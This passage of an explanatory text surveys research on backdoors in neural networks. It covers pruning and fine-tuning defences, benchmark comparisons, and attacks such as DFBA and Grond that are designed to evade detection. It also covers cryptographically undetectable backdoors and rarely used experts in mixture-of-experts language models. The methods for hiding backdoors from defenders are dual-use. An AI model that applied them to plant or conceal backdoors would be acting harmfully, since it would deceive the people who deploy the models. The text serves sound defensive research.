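A ReLU discards information that a defender could use. The three sums in the table above were originally −0.7, −0.5 and −0.1, but the neuron's output was zero each time. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), examined the values before the ReLU, which they call pre-activations. Over many images, a neuron's pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve. In a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered images form two separate curves. If a share ρ of the training images contains the trigger, the distribution over the whole training set is:

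(1 − ρ) × N(μ, σ²) + ρ × N(μ̂, σ̂²)

N(μ, σ²) is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and symbols with a hat refer to the triggered images. The two curves nearly coincide for harmless neurons.

The researchers developed one test for a defender who has the poisoned training set and another for a defender who has only the network and some clean images. The first uses differential entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution *p* is:

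h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy. The test therefore rescales each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and treats unusually low entropy as suspicious. Suppose a neuron's values have a mean of 0 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and 10% of the images contain the trigger. After rescaling, its entropy is about 0.59, compared with 1.42 for a single bell curve.

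The second test is closer to the buyer's situation. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers. During training, it keeps a running record of each channel's mean and variance, and the finished network uses these numbers on new inputs. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the record includes the triggered images. The defender measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and compares them with the recorded μ̃ and σ̃ through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

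D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − ½

In the same example, the recorded mean is 1 and the recorded variance is 10, so D is about 0.75. D is zero for a harmless neuron whose statistics match. The defender removes neurons whose D is unusually high for their layer. On CIFAR-10, the default threshold is three standard deviations above the layer's average.

The mismatch can reveal a backdoor that is completely silent on the clean images, because the training data causes it. On CIFAR-10, the divergence test reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.3% to 3.2%, and the entropy test reduced it to 2.5%. Both lowered clean accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues used 500 clean images for the divergence test, but ten were enough for three of the attacks. The test was less effective against triggers that imitate reflections in glass. On Tiny ImageNet, a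 harder dataset with 200 classes, it reduced the success rate of such an attack from 80.6% to 23.8%.

According to Zheng and colleagues, their methods work only if the means for clean and triggered images differ strongly in backdoor neurons and hardly at all in others. The divergence test also needs a record that reflects the poisoned training. Zheng and colleagues left out attacks that modify a network's weights directly, which may not leave any triggered images in the record. When the attacker does poison the data, poisoning fewer images leaves a weaker trace. In the example, D would fall from 0.75 to about 0.10 if 1% of the images contained the trigger instead of 10%.

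### Measuring sensitivity from the weights alone

The same four researchers also published a defence that needs no data. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, started from the fact that a small trigger causes a large change in a network's answer. Some channels must therefore react strongly to a small change in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a function *g* measures the strongest possible reaction. It is the smallest number *L* for which, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x′*:

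‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The bars denote the size of a change, calculated as the square root of the sum of squares. An exact value for each channel would be hard to compute, but the weights give an upper limit. For channel *k* in layer *l* of a ReLU network:

L ≤ ‖w_k‖ × s(W₁) × s(W₂) × … × s(W_(l−1))

Here w_k is the channel's own weights, and s(W) is the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender need only compare the channels' own weights. In practice, Channel Lipschitzness pruning arranges each channel's weights as a matrix, computes that matrix's largest stretching factor, and removes every channel whose factor exceeds the layer's average by more than *u* standard deviations.

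The sticker-detecting neuron has weights of 0.5 and 3, so ‖w‖ is about 3.04. A neuron with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 would have a value of about 0.78. The formula doesn't include the bias. If the sticker-detecting neuron had a bias of 0 instead of −1, it would fire on every reddish image and no longer be dormant, but its value would still be about 3.04.

To check the idea, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's activations changed when they added the trigger to test images. Most channels with an extreme change also had an unusually high limit. With *u* = 3, pruning reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Pruning took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. On Tiny ImageNet, with *u* = 5, attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy fell by one point.

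A defender without data cannot check the choice of *u*. Values between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well on most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. Zheng and colleagues also found that, for some attacks, only a narrow range of values removes the backdoor and preserves accuracy.

FANCI is the chip method closest to channel Lipschitzness pruning, since it also needs only the design and runs no tests. But FANCI flags wires whose inputs have very little influence, whereas channel Lipschitzness pruning flags channels that are too sensitive. They differ because FANCI's control value is an average over all input combinations, and a trigger input matters on very few of them. The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case, and even a rare trigger must have a large effect when it appears. A worst-case measure would be useless in a chip, because any input that matters at all can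 flip the output from 0 to 1, which is the largest possible effect.

As with FANCI, an attacker can calculate the score before delivery, and could evade detection by keeping the weights of the backdoor's channels within the normal range for their layer.

### Large weights that do little for clean images

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found evidence that some attacks already do this. They tested channel Lipschitzness pruning on three attacks that manipulate features inside the network or optimise the trigger along with the backdoor, and the attacks still succeeded 59% to 66% of the time. For two of the attacks, they suggested that the backdoor channels had unusually small weights, which made them hard to distinguish from idle channels.

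Their own method compares the size of a channel's weights with the channel's importance, which they define as the increase in error on clean images when the defender removes it. In ordinary networks, channels with larger weights tend to be more important. Backdoor channels break this pattern because they have additional weights that serve only the trigger. The defender therefore looks for masks that shrink the weights as far as possible while keeping the error on clean images low:

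minimise (error with the masks) + λ × (sum over channels of mask × weight size)

The defender first trains a copy of the network to misclassify clean images, which shrinks the weights that serve the ordinary task and exposes backdoor channels with small weights. A separate step identifies channels essential for clean accuracy and protects them from removal, because many channels in Li, Jiang and Yi's networks contributed to both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

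Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, published in 2023, also begins by making the network unlearn the clean task. It then searches for masks that restore accuracy and removes the channels that this step flags as suspect. In tests by Li and colleagues with 500 clean images and ten attacks, it reduced average attack success to 7.6%. Magnitude-based pruning reduced it from 99.4% to 4.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

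Some attacks survived the defences better than others. One of the attacks that manipulate internal features still worked 20.4% of the time after magnitude-based pruning and 25.7% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. Magnitude-based pruning was also less effective when the backdoor was weak. The researchers trained a network on only 250 poisoned images in which the trigger shifted every class to the next one. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time before pruning and 44.4% afterwards.

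### Pruning defences in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, fine-tuning had become more common than pruning in the research literature because it usually performed better. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) argued that pruning was still worth pursuing because it shows which parameters caused the backdoor and works better when clean data is scarce. They thought its results were weaker because the right parameters are hard to find.

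Their method learns a mask and its inverse together. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, while the inverse should keep the backdoor. This gives the defender a check that fine-pruning lacks, because the removed part should itself behave like a backdoor. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, each parameter has a value *a* and a selection value *s*, both between 0 and 1:

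mask = S(k(a − 0.5)) + s × S(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = S(k(0.5 − a)) + s × S(k(a − 0.5))

S is the logistic function, S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *k* controls how steeply. When *s* is 0 and *k* is large, a parameter with *a* above 0.5 has a mask close to 1 and an inverse close to 0, so it belongs only to the ordinary task, while a parameter with *a* below 0.5 belongs only to the backdoor. When *s* is 1, both masks equal 1 for any *a*. The method can therefore keep parameters that both tasks need, whereas earlier pruning methods had to either keep or remove them.

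The defender doesn't have the trigger, so the method searches for a substitute: a small change to each clean image that causes a wrong answer in the network with the inverse mask. It then adjusts the mask so that these changes no longer work in the repaired network, and repeats both steps. Dunnett and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier pruning defences and is competitive with the best fine-tuning. The repaired networks were particularly good at giving the correct answer on images that contained the trigger. A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee this, because a network can avoid the attacker's label and still be wrong.

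In *CL-Guard* (2026), Xiao, Huang and colleagues estimate how much each neuron contributes to the network's answers on clean images, and choose a critical set of about 60% of the neurons. They then train the network with the other neurons masked out. Finally, they train two linked versions of the network together, one with only the strongest weights and one with all of them, to recover the lost accuracy.

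Xiao and colleagues tested their method against five others, using 10% of the clean training data. The averages below cover 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success. Zhu and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware fine-tuning in 2023.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% / 97.2% | 57.2% / 97.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.8% / 23.2% | 52.6% / 37.8% |
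| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 86.1% / 81.5% | 53.2% / 67.2% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 92.8% / 8.0% | 49.7% / 33.5% |
| CL-Guard | 92.5% / 2.6% | 52.5% / 2.1% |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning did far worse in Xiao and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it left attack success at 86.2% and lowered clean accuracy to 58.4%, compared with 0.45% and 90.2% in Wu and Wang's experiments. Against another attack, it changed neither attack success nor clean accuracy, so it apparently removed nothing that mattered. Xiao and colleagues used a slightly different architecture and the default settings of a public benchmark, which may explain the gap. A buyer would also have trouble choosing the right settings, because they can't tune a defence against a trigger they don't have. Wu and Wang suggested tuning the method on a known attack first, since the settings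 had similar effects across the attacks they tried.

A defence's effectiveness can also vary more between attacks than its average suggests. On Tiny ImageNet, sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced the success rates of five of the nine attacks to below 1% but left three at 85% or higher. Xiao and colleagues' method was more consistent, with no attack succeeding more than 8% of the time on either dataset, but it lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by nearly five percentage points.

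CL-Guard measures a neuron's contribution instead of its activity, but it relies on an assumption close to that of fine-pruning. It assumes that backdoor neurons contribute little on clean images, so few of them enter the critical set. A backdoor that shares neurons with the ordinary task, as in the pruning-aware attack of 2018, would violate this assumption. The further training is meant to weaken any backdoor neurons that remain. All 11 attacks in the tests were published before CL-Guard, so the tests don't establish how well this would work against an attacker who knew the method.

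## Two comparative tests, in 2020 and 2025, and backdoors spread over many neurons

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose which attacks to test it on. Two later papers compared existing defences across a wide range of attacks. Both included fine-pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest. Most of the backdoors survived fine-pruning in both papers.

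### Nine backdoored networks

For the 2020 comparison, Veldanda and Garg trained nine backdoored networks and applied several published defences to them, including one from *Fine-Pruning*, a paper Garg had co-written. They counted a backdoor as removed if its success rate fell below 20%, which they called a generous standard.

| Task | Trigger | Attack success before | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
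| Digits | Small pattern | 95.9% | 57.4% |
| Digits | Fixed noise | 100% | 14.7% |
| Small photographs | Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Traffic signs | Post-it note | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs | Photographic filter | 90.1% | 45.5% |
| Faces | Sunglasses | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Faces | Lipstick | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Faces | Lipstick, coloured eyebrows or sunglasses, all with the same target | 92.2%, 92.2%, 100% | 45.0%, 64.7%, 94.9% |
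| Faces | The same three, each with its own target | 91.5%, 91.4%, 100% | 52.4%, 82.3%, 0% |

Fine-pruning met the standard on only one network, the digit reader with the noise trigger. The sunglasses result is the most informative because fine-pruning had completely removed a backdoor with the same trigger in the 2018 experiments. Veldanda and Garg had changed only ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). In their network, clean faces also activated the backdoor neurons, so those neurons were no longer among the least active and pruning could not isolate them.

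The pruning-aware attack of 2018 had a similar effect, but its attacker knew about the defence and built decoys. Here nobody designed the backdoor to survive pruning. However, Veldanda and Garg searched through many settings to find such networks, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. An attacker who trains the network could do the same search.

Fine-pruning eliminated the response to sunglasses in the last network in the table, but the eyebrow trigger still worked 82.3% of the time. A defender who could check only the sunglasses would have declared the network clean.

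None of the other defences worked on all nine networks either. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger for each label, succeeded on three. On two of these, it worked only after Veldanda and Garg supplied the attacker's target label. They concluded that defence papers tested too few training settings, assumed too much about the trigger, and often ignored attackers who know the defence.

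Part of this criticism still applied five years later. Abad and colleagues found that only nine of the 183 papers they reviewed reported how well hidden the tested attacks were. They recommended testing each defence against backdoors hidden in different ways, such as in the image, the activations or the weights, rather than against many attacks of the same kind.

### A trigger made of two shapes

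Veldanda and Garg tested ABS on the network whose backdoor works only if both a triangle and a square are in the picture. ABS forces one neuron at a time to high values and checks whether any label's score rises. It failed to detect the backdoor. They could run ABS on only this one of the nine networks, because the published program accepted only one dataset and one architecture.

A backdoor spread over two neurons can escape a test that changes one neuron at a time. Suppose a network gives a stop sign a score of 6 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit". One neuron detects yellow triangles and adds 3 to the "speed limit" score, and another does the same for red squares. Setting only one of these neurons to the value it takes when its shape is present raises "speed limit" to 5, so the network still answers "stop". When both shapes are present, "speed limit" reaches 8 and the network gives that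 answer instead. The output layer adds the two neurons' contributions, so no single neuron has to detect both shapes.

The two neurons needn't be dormant either, since yellow triangles and red squares both occur in ordinary pictures. If each appears independently in one picture in 50, they appear together in one in 2,500. A defender who recorded activity on 1,000 clean images would see each neuron fire about 20 times, but would probably never see both fire on the same image.

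### Twelve attacks against nine repairs

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published attacks and 17 defences. They tested all 12 attacks against the nine defences that try to repair a network, four by pruning and five by fine-tuning. The other eight defences detect backdoored networks, triggered inputs or poisoned training images.

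The main experiment used the ResNet-18 architecture and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Before any repair, every attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. Xu, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as surviving if its success rate stayed above 60%. The averages are over the 12 attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that survived, of 12 | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 7 | 56.3% |
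| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1 | 15.8% |
| Channel Lipschitzness pruning | 2 | 22.7% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 1 | 22.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5 | 42.7% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 0 | 5.4% |
| I-BAU | 2 | 28.4% |
| Feature shift tuning | 2 | 30.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 4 | 38.0% |

I-BAU and BTI-DBF look for image changes that mislead the network and then train it to resist them. Feature shift tuning retrains the network while pushing its internal features away from their original values.

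Fine-pruning was the least effective of the nine. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights, stopped six of the seven attacks that survived fine-pruning. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on average, compared with 0.9 for fine-pruning. The 60% line is lenient. By Veldanda and Garg's stricter 20% standard, fine-pruning removed five of the 12 backdoors and Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed eight.

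These rankings depend on the experiment. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, also tested both defences with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success after each defence for BadNets and for an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image.

| Defence and attack | Xu, Liu and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues |
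|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, BadNets | 71.7% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, blended pattern | 100.0% | 14.0% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, BadNets | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, blended pattern | 0.3% | 91.1% |

The two groups used different shares of poisoned images and different amounts of clean data, among other things. Results also depend on the dataset. Iwahana and colleagues found that, after fine-pruning, six attacks had an average success rate of 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and 65.4% on traffic signs. Veldanda and Garg's warning about training settings therefore also applies to the newer defences, and a buyer can't infer from one benchmark that a defence will work on their own network.

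### Trigger-activated change

To find out why pruning by sensitivity worked so often, Xu, Liu and colleagues used a measure that Zheng and colleagues had introduced in 2022, called trigger-activated change:

trigger-activated change = average over clean images x of ‖f(x with the trigger) − f(x)‖

Here *f* is the neuron's output. For a convolutional channel, which has an output at each position, the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For a single number, they denote the size of the difference. Five neurons could, for example, have these values:

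| Neuron | Output on clean images | Output with the trigger | Trigger-activated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant until the trigger appears | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Used only for the ordinary task | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Shared by the task and the backdoor | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Suppressed by the trigger | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Activation-frequency screening can't distinguish the idle neuron from the dormant backdoor neuron, and it wouldn't flag the last two. Trigger-activated change identifies all three neurons that respond to the trigger.

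A defender can't compute this measure, because half of the calculation requires images that contain the trigger. Someone who had the trigger could repair the network more directly, by training it to give the right answers on triggered images. The measure is therefore a research tool for checking how close a practical defence comes to finding the right neurons.

Xu, Liu and colleagues calculated it for 512 neurons in a late layer of each network. In the networks backdoored with existing attacks, some neurons had much higher values than in a clean network. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold such that removing every neuron above it eliminated the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. Most of these backdoors therefore depended on a limited number of prominent neurons, even when the attack's designers had made the trigger invisible or made the internal features of clean and triggered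 images similar. Fine-pruning missed many of them because a neuron can be prominent in this sense without being quiet on clean images.

### A backdoor carried by one neuron per layer

DFBA, one of the 12 attacks, is close to the ideal case for a search of dormant neurons. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) describe how it directly changes a few weights of a trained network. The backdoor uses one neuron in each layer before the output layer. Cao and colleagues tested it in ten combinations of network and dataset. Every triggered image activated the backdoor. No clean test image activated it in nine of the combinations, and one out of 10,000 did in the tenth.

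In the 2025 comparison, fine-pruning had its best result against DFBA, reducing the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.03% and lowering clean accuracy by 2.1 points. The other three pruning methods brought the success rate below 10%, but I-BAU and BTI-DBF left it at 100%. Cao and colleagues attribute a similar failure of Neural Cleanse to the backdoor's inactivity, and the same explanation probably applies here. A dormant ReLU neuron has a slope of zero, so a search cannot detect that the neuron matters by making small changes to a clean image.

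Cao and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning on clean images leaves the backdoor's weights unchanged if none of those images activates it. In their own experiments, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after fine-tuning, but in the 2025 comparison, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 10.1%. The proof doesn't exclude this, because fine-tuning can still change the rest of the network. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would weaken even a dormant neuron.

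The two papers also appear to disagree about fine-pruning, which Cao and colleagues report that DFBA survives. They tested a modified version in which clean images also activate the backdoor's neurons, but much less strongly than triggered images do. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had warned in 2018 that a backdoor could depend on how strongly a neuron activates. The modified attack still succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 after fine-pruning. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the published default settings, so they presumably tested the dormant version.

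Cao and colleagues then considered a defender who knows about DFBA and removes every first-layer neuron that is always zero on clean images. They modified the attack further so that the backdoor's neuron had a higher average activation on clean images than many of its neighbours. The attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. These modifications invalidate the proof about fine-tuning, which requires the neurons to be dormant, but in the experiments the version built to survive fine-pruning also survived 50 rounds of fine-tuning.

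### Grond

Xu, Liu and colleagues designed Grond, an attack that assumes the attacker controls the training. Its trigger is a change to the whole image that is too faint for people to see. Grond spreads the backdoor over many neurons so that none stands out by its weights or its response to the trigger.

Before any defence, Grond succeeded 98.0% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 93.4%. Its success rate was 99.7% after fine-pruning, which evidently removed nothing that the backdoor depended on. The rate was 94.0% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 87.9% after channel Lipschitzness pruning and 85.2% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

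The researchers also gave the defender the trigger and removed the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change. This had worked well against the ten earlier attacks, but with Grond it lowered clean accuracy, because the neurons that responded most to the trigger also served the ordinary task. Pruning would therefore need more than a better estimate of each neuron's response to the trigger. The *DeTrust* trojans posed the same obstacle for FANCI.

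In at least one comparison, spreading the backdoor accounted for most of its resistance to a defence. On the InceptionNeXt architecture, sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 2.4% when the backdoor was not spread out, but left it at 92.0% when a backdoor with the same trigger was spread out. Channel Lipschitzness pruning left the success rate at about 97% in both cases, so the choice of trigger also protects the backdoor against some defences.

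### Which defences weakened Grond

In the main experiment, sharpness-aware fine-tuning weakened Grond the most, leaving its success rate between 76.9% and 80.1%, depending on how many training images the researchers had poisoned. On traffic signs, the fine-tuning reduced the rate from 95.4% to 71.8%.

Some defences did far better on other architectures. I-BAU reduced Grond to 14.5% on one VGG16 network but left it at 76.5% on another, where the researchers had computed the trigger differently. On DenseNet121, sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced it to 23.9% with one trigger and 16.9% with another. On InceptionNeXt, the corresponding figures were 2.2% and 90.1%. The paper's claim that Grond bypasses most defences is fair, but Grond's resistance varies much more than the main experiment suggests.

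Grond did better on large networks. Xu, Liu and colleagues adapted it to vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same kind of architecture as most language models. The attack still succeeded at least 85% of the time against three fine-tuning defences on every transformer they tried. They did not test pruning on these networks.

The five methods for detecting backdoored networks also did poorly. The researchers trained 20 Grond networks at each of three poisoning rates, and no method flagged more than five of the 20. Searching the training data for poisoned images worked better, though the buyer of a finished network usually can't do this. When 5% of the data was poisoned, a method called CT found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 clean ones. When only 1% was poisoned, it found 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean images.

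*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a measurement study from October 2026, proposes common measures for the traces that attacks leave in images, internal features and weights. It describes Grond as an attempt to leave few traces in the weights while keeping the trigger imperceptible, and repeats the report by Grond's designers that it resists several feature-based detectors.

### Looking for a direction instead of a neuron

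The method that Iwahana and colleagues propose estimates the trigger's effect on a whole layer, so it doesn't need any single neuron to stand out. It works on the last layer before the output. For each class *k*, the defender looks for the smallest change *s* to that layer's activations that would make the network assign every clean image to *k*:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image i and every other class j

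Here x̂ᵢ is the list of the layer's activations for image *i*, w_k is the list of weights that lead from those neurons to the score for *k*, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the defender suspects that class is the attacker's target. The defender then fine-tunes the network until it gives the correct answers even with *s* added.

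In the earlier traffic-sign example, "stop" leads "speed limit" by four points, and the sticker-detecting neuron feeds into "speed limit" with a weight of 4. Raising that neuron's output by 1 closes the gap, so ‖s‖ is 1. Now suppose that 16 neurons, each with a weight of 1, replace that neuron. Raising each one's output by 0.25 also closes the gap, and ‖s‖ is √(16 × 0.25²), which is again 1. No single neuron changes much, but the total change is as small as before and equally suspicious.

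On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On traffic signs, it reduced the average from 99.0% to 2.4%. The target class always needed the smallest change, by a margin large enough to identify it. The six attacks didn't include Grond, which would be a more demanding test. The method assumes that the backdoor makes the target class unusually easy to reach, and an attacker who knows this could try to build a backdoor that doesn't.

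### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The experiments do not show whether a better test could always find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some networks it could not, if certain cryptographic problems are hard. In their example, a bank orders a loan classifier from an outside company. The company can later have any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

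In this definition, the attacker's training method produces a classifier and a secret key that lets the attacker reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The result depends on what the defender is allowed to examine.

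The first proof applies to any classifier but assumes that the defender can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoored classifier behaves differently only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Without the key, finding any such input is infeasible, even for a defender who can see the weights. No amount of MERO-style testing would activate this trigger.

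A defender who examines the weights might still recognise the part that verifies signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. That part's output should also stay the same on all clean inputs, so a search for inactive units could flag it, along with many harmless units. Fine-tuning might not remove it, because the paper shows that anyone can add one layer to a network, with a moderate increase in size, so that its outputs stay the same and further training by gradient descent does not change it.

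The second proof gives the defender the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random, where training sets only the output weights. One version uses the cosine as its activation function, and the classifier's answer is the sign of:

w₁cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂ · x + b₂)) + …

The weights gᵢ and the constants bᵢ are random, and training chooses the wᵢ. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and interferes only with the random numbers. The trigger reverses the sign of every cosine in the sum, which reverses the answer. The backdoor therefore uses all the hidden neurons. A second version uses ReLU neurons.

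This proof rules out screening by activation frequency. Recording how often each neuron is active takes little computing time, and the defender in the proof has everything needed to do it. If backdoored networks had neurons that were active noticeably less often than those in networks without backdoors, the defender could use the recording to tell the two apart, and so solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

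Each result rests on a different assumption. The signature-based backdoor requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography needs them, but their existence is unproven, and a proof would also settle the open P versus NP problem. A weakness in one signature scheme would not undermine the result, because the attacker could use another.

The cosine version assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on related problems. The proof needs only the hardest lattices to resist attack, so an algorithm that exploits the special structure of some lattices would not refute the assumption. The ReLU version assumes that it is hard to detect a planted clique, which is a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. None of these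 assumptions has been proved, and a new algorithm could overturn any of them.

The second proof is also far from covering the networks people use, which have many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their backdoors could survive such training. Two papers from May 2026 try to close this gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* defines undetectability for pre-trained models against a defender who has all the weights and knows the general attack method. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* extends the idea to modern architectures and reports high attack success after every defence it tested.

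It may still be possible to disable a backdoor that can't be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's answers over many randomly disturbed copies of each input, which removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the disturbance. But larger disturbances make the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows their size can choose a larger trigger. For buyers who outsource only the computation, they also consider requiring a proof that the trainer ran the agreed method. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only those.

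## Rarely used experts in mixture-of-experts language models

Mixture-of-experts language models leave most of their neurons idle for each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas in the networks described so far, every neuron computes an output for every input, even if that output is zero. Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of these process each token. *Patterns behind Chaos* (Yu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes large models of this kind as the most widely used open-weight models since early 2025. Some experts run much less often than others, and these rarely used experts are an obvious place to look for a backdoor. Researchers have put a backdoor in such experts. Removing the rarely used experts stopped the backdoor but made the model much worse at its ordinary work.

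### How the router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has N experts, E₁ to E_N, and a small component called the router. For each token, the layer receives a list of numbers *x*. The router computes a score sᵢ for each expert from *x* and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N))

It selects the K experts with the highest probabilities. Many models then rescale these K probabilities so that they add up to 1. The results are the weights gᵢ, and every other expert has a weight of zero. The layer's output is:

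output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two per token. If the router gives experts 3 and 7 the highest probabilities, 0.30 and 0.20, their weights become 0.6 and 0.4. The output is 0.6E₃(x) + 0.4E₇(x), and the other six experts don't run.

An expert's usage is the share of tokens that the router sends to it:

usage of expert i = tokens routed to expert i / all tokens

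Each token goes to K experts, so the usages in a layer add up to K and their average is K/N. In the example, the average is 2/8, or 25%. The usages of individual experts could look like this on two kinds of text:

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Dialogues | 45% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 5% | 25% | 20% | 45% |

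A defender who tested this layer on film reviews would suspect expert 8 first. On dialogues, it is one of the two busiest experts.

### The closest counterpart to a rare net

Experts resemble a chip's rare nets more closely than neurons do, because an expert either processes a token or doesn't. A neuron can be slightly active, so the defender has to decide how much activity counts. Experts are also few enough to list. Qwen3-30B has 6,144 of them (128 in each of 48 layers), and the router's choices show exactly when each one runs.

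The resemblance is limited because even a rarely used expert is usually more active than a hardware trojan's trigger. An expert used for 1% of tokens runs about five times in a 500-token prompt. If it contains a backdoor, something other than low usage has to keep the backdoor inactive during those runs. An expert is also a network itself, so it can perform an ordinary task and also contain a backdoor.

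Developers try to prevent very low usage. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains, rarely used experts get too little training, while the busiest ones slow the whole model down. A common remedy adds a penalty during training:

balancing loss = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the share of routed tokens that expert *i* receives, and Pᵢ is its average probability. Perfectly even routing gives a loss of 1. Another method adds a bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias for busy experts and raising it for idle ones.

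A low balancing loss doesn't guarantee that every expert is in use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. The router sends each token to one expert, whose probability is only slightly higher than those of many experts that are never selected. With eight active experts and 56 that never run, the loss can be as low as about 0.14, which is lower than the loss under perfect balance.

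### Usage in released models

Released models range from using their experts nearly evenly to using them very unevenly. Yu and colleagues recorded the routing in four models with 235 billion to a trillion parameters on more than 24,000 requests. In one layer of Llama 4 Maverick, some experts ran over 16 times as often as the average. The model has 128 experts per layer and uses one per token, so the average expert processes 0.8% of tokens and the busiest processed more than 12.5%.

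*Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was run on mathematics problems, a single expert out of 32 in at least one layer received up to 20% of all assignments, compared with about 3% under even routing. Each token goes to four experts, so this expert processed up to about 80% of the tokens. *SmallThinker* (2025), which describes a family of models for personal devices, reports that 70% to 80% of experts were active on fewer than 14% of tokens in each of four datasets, while the rest were active on 40% to 60%.

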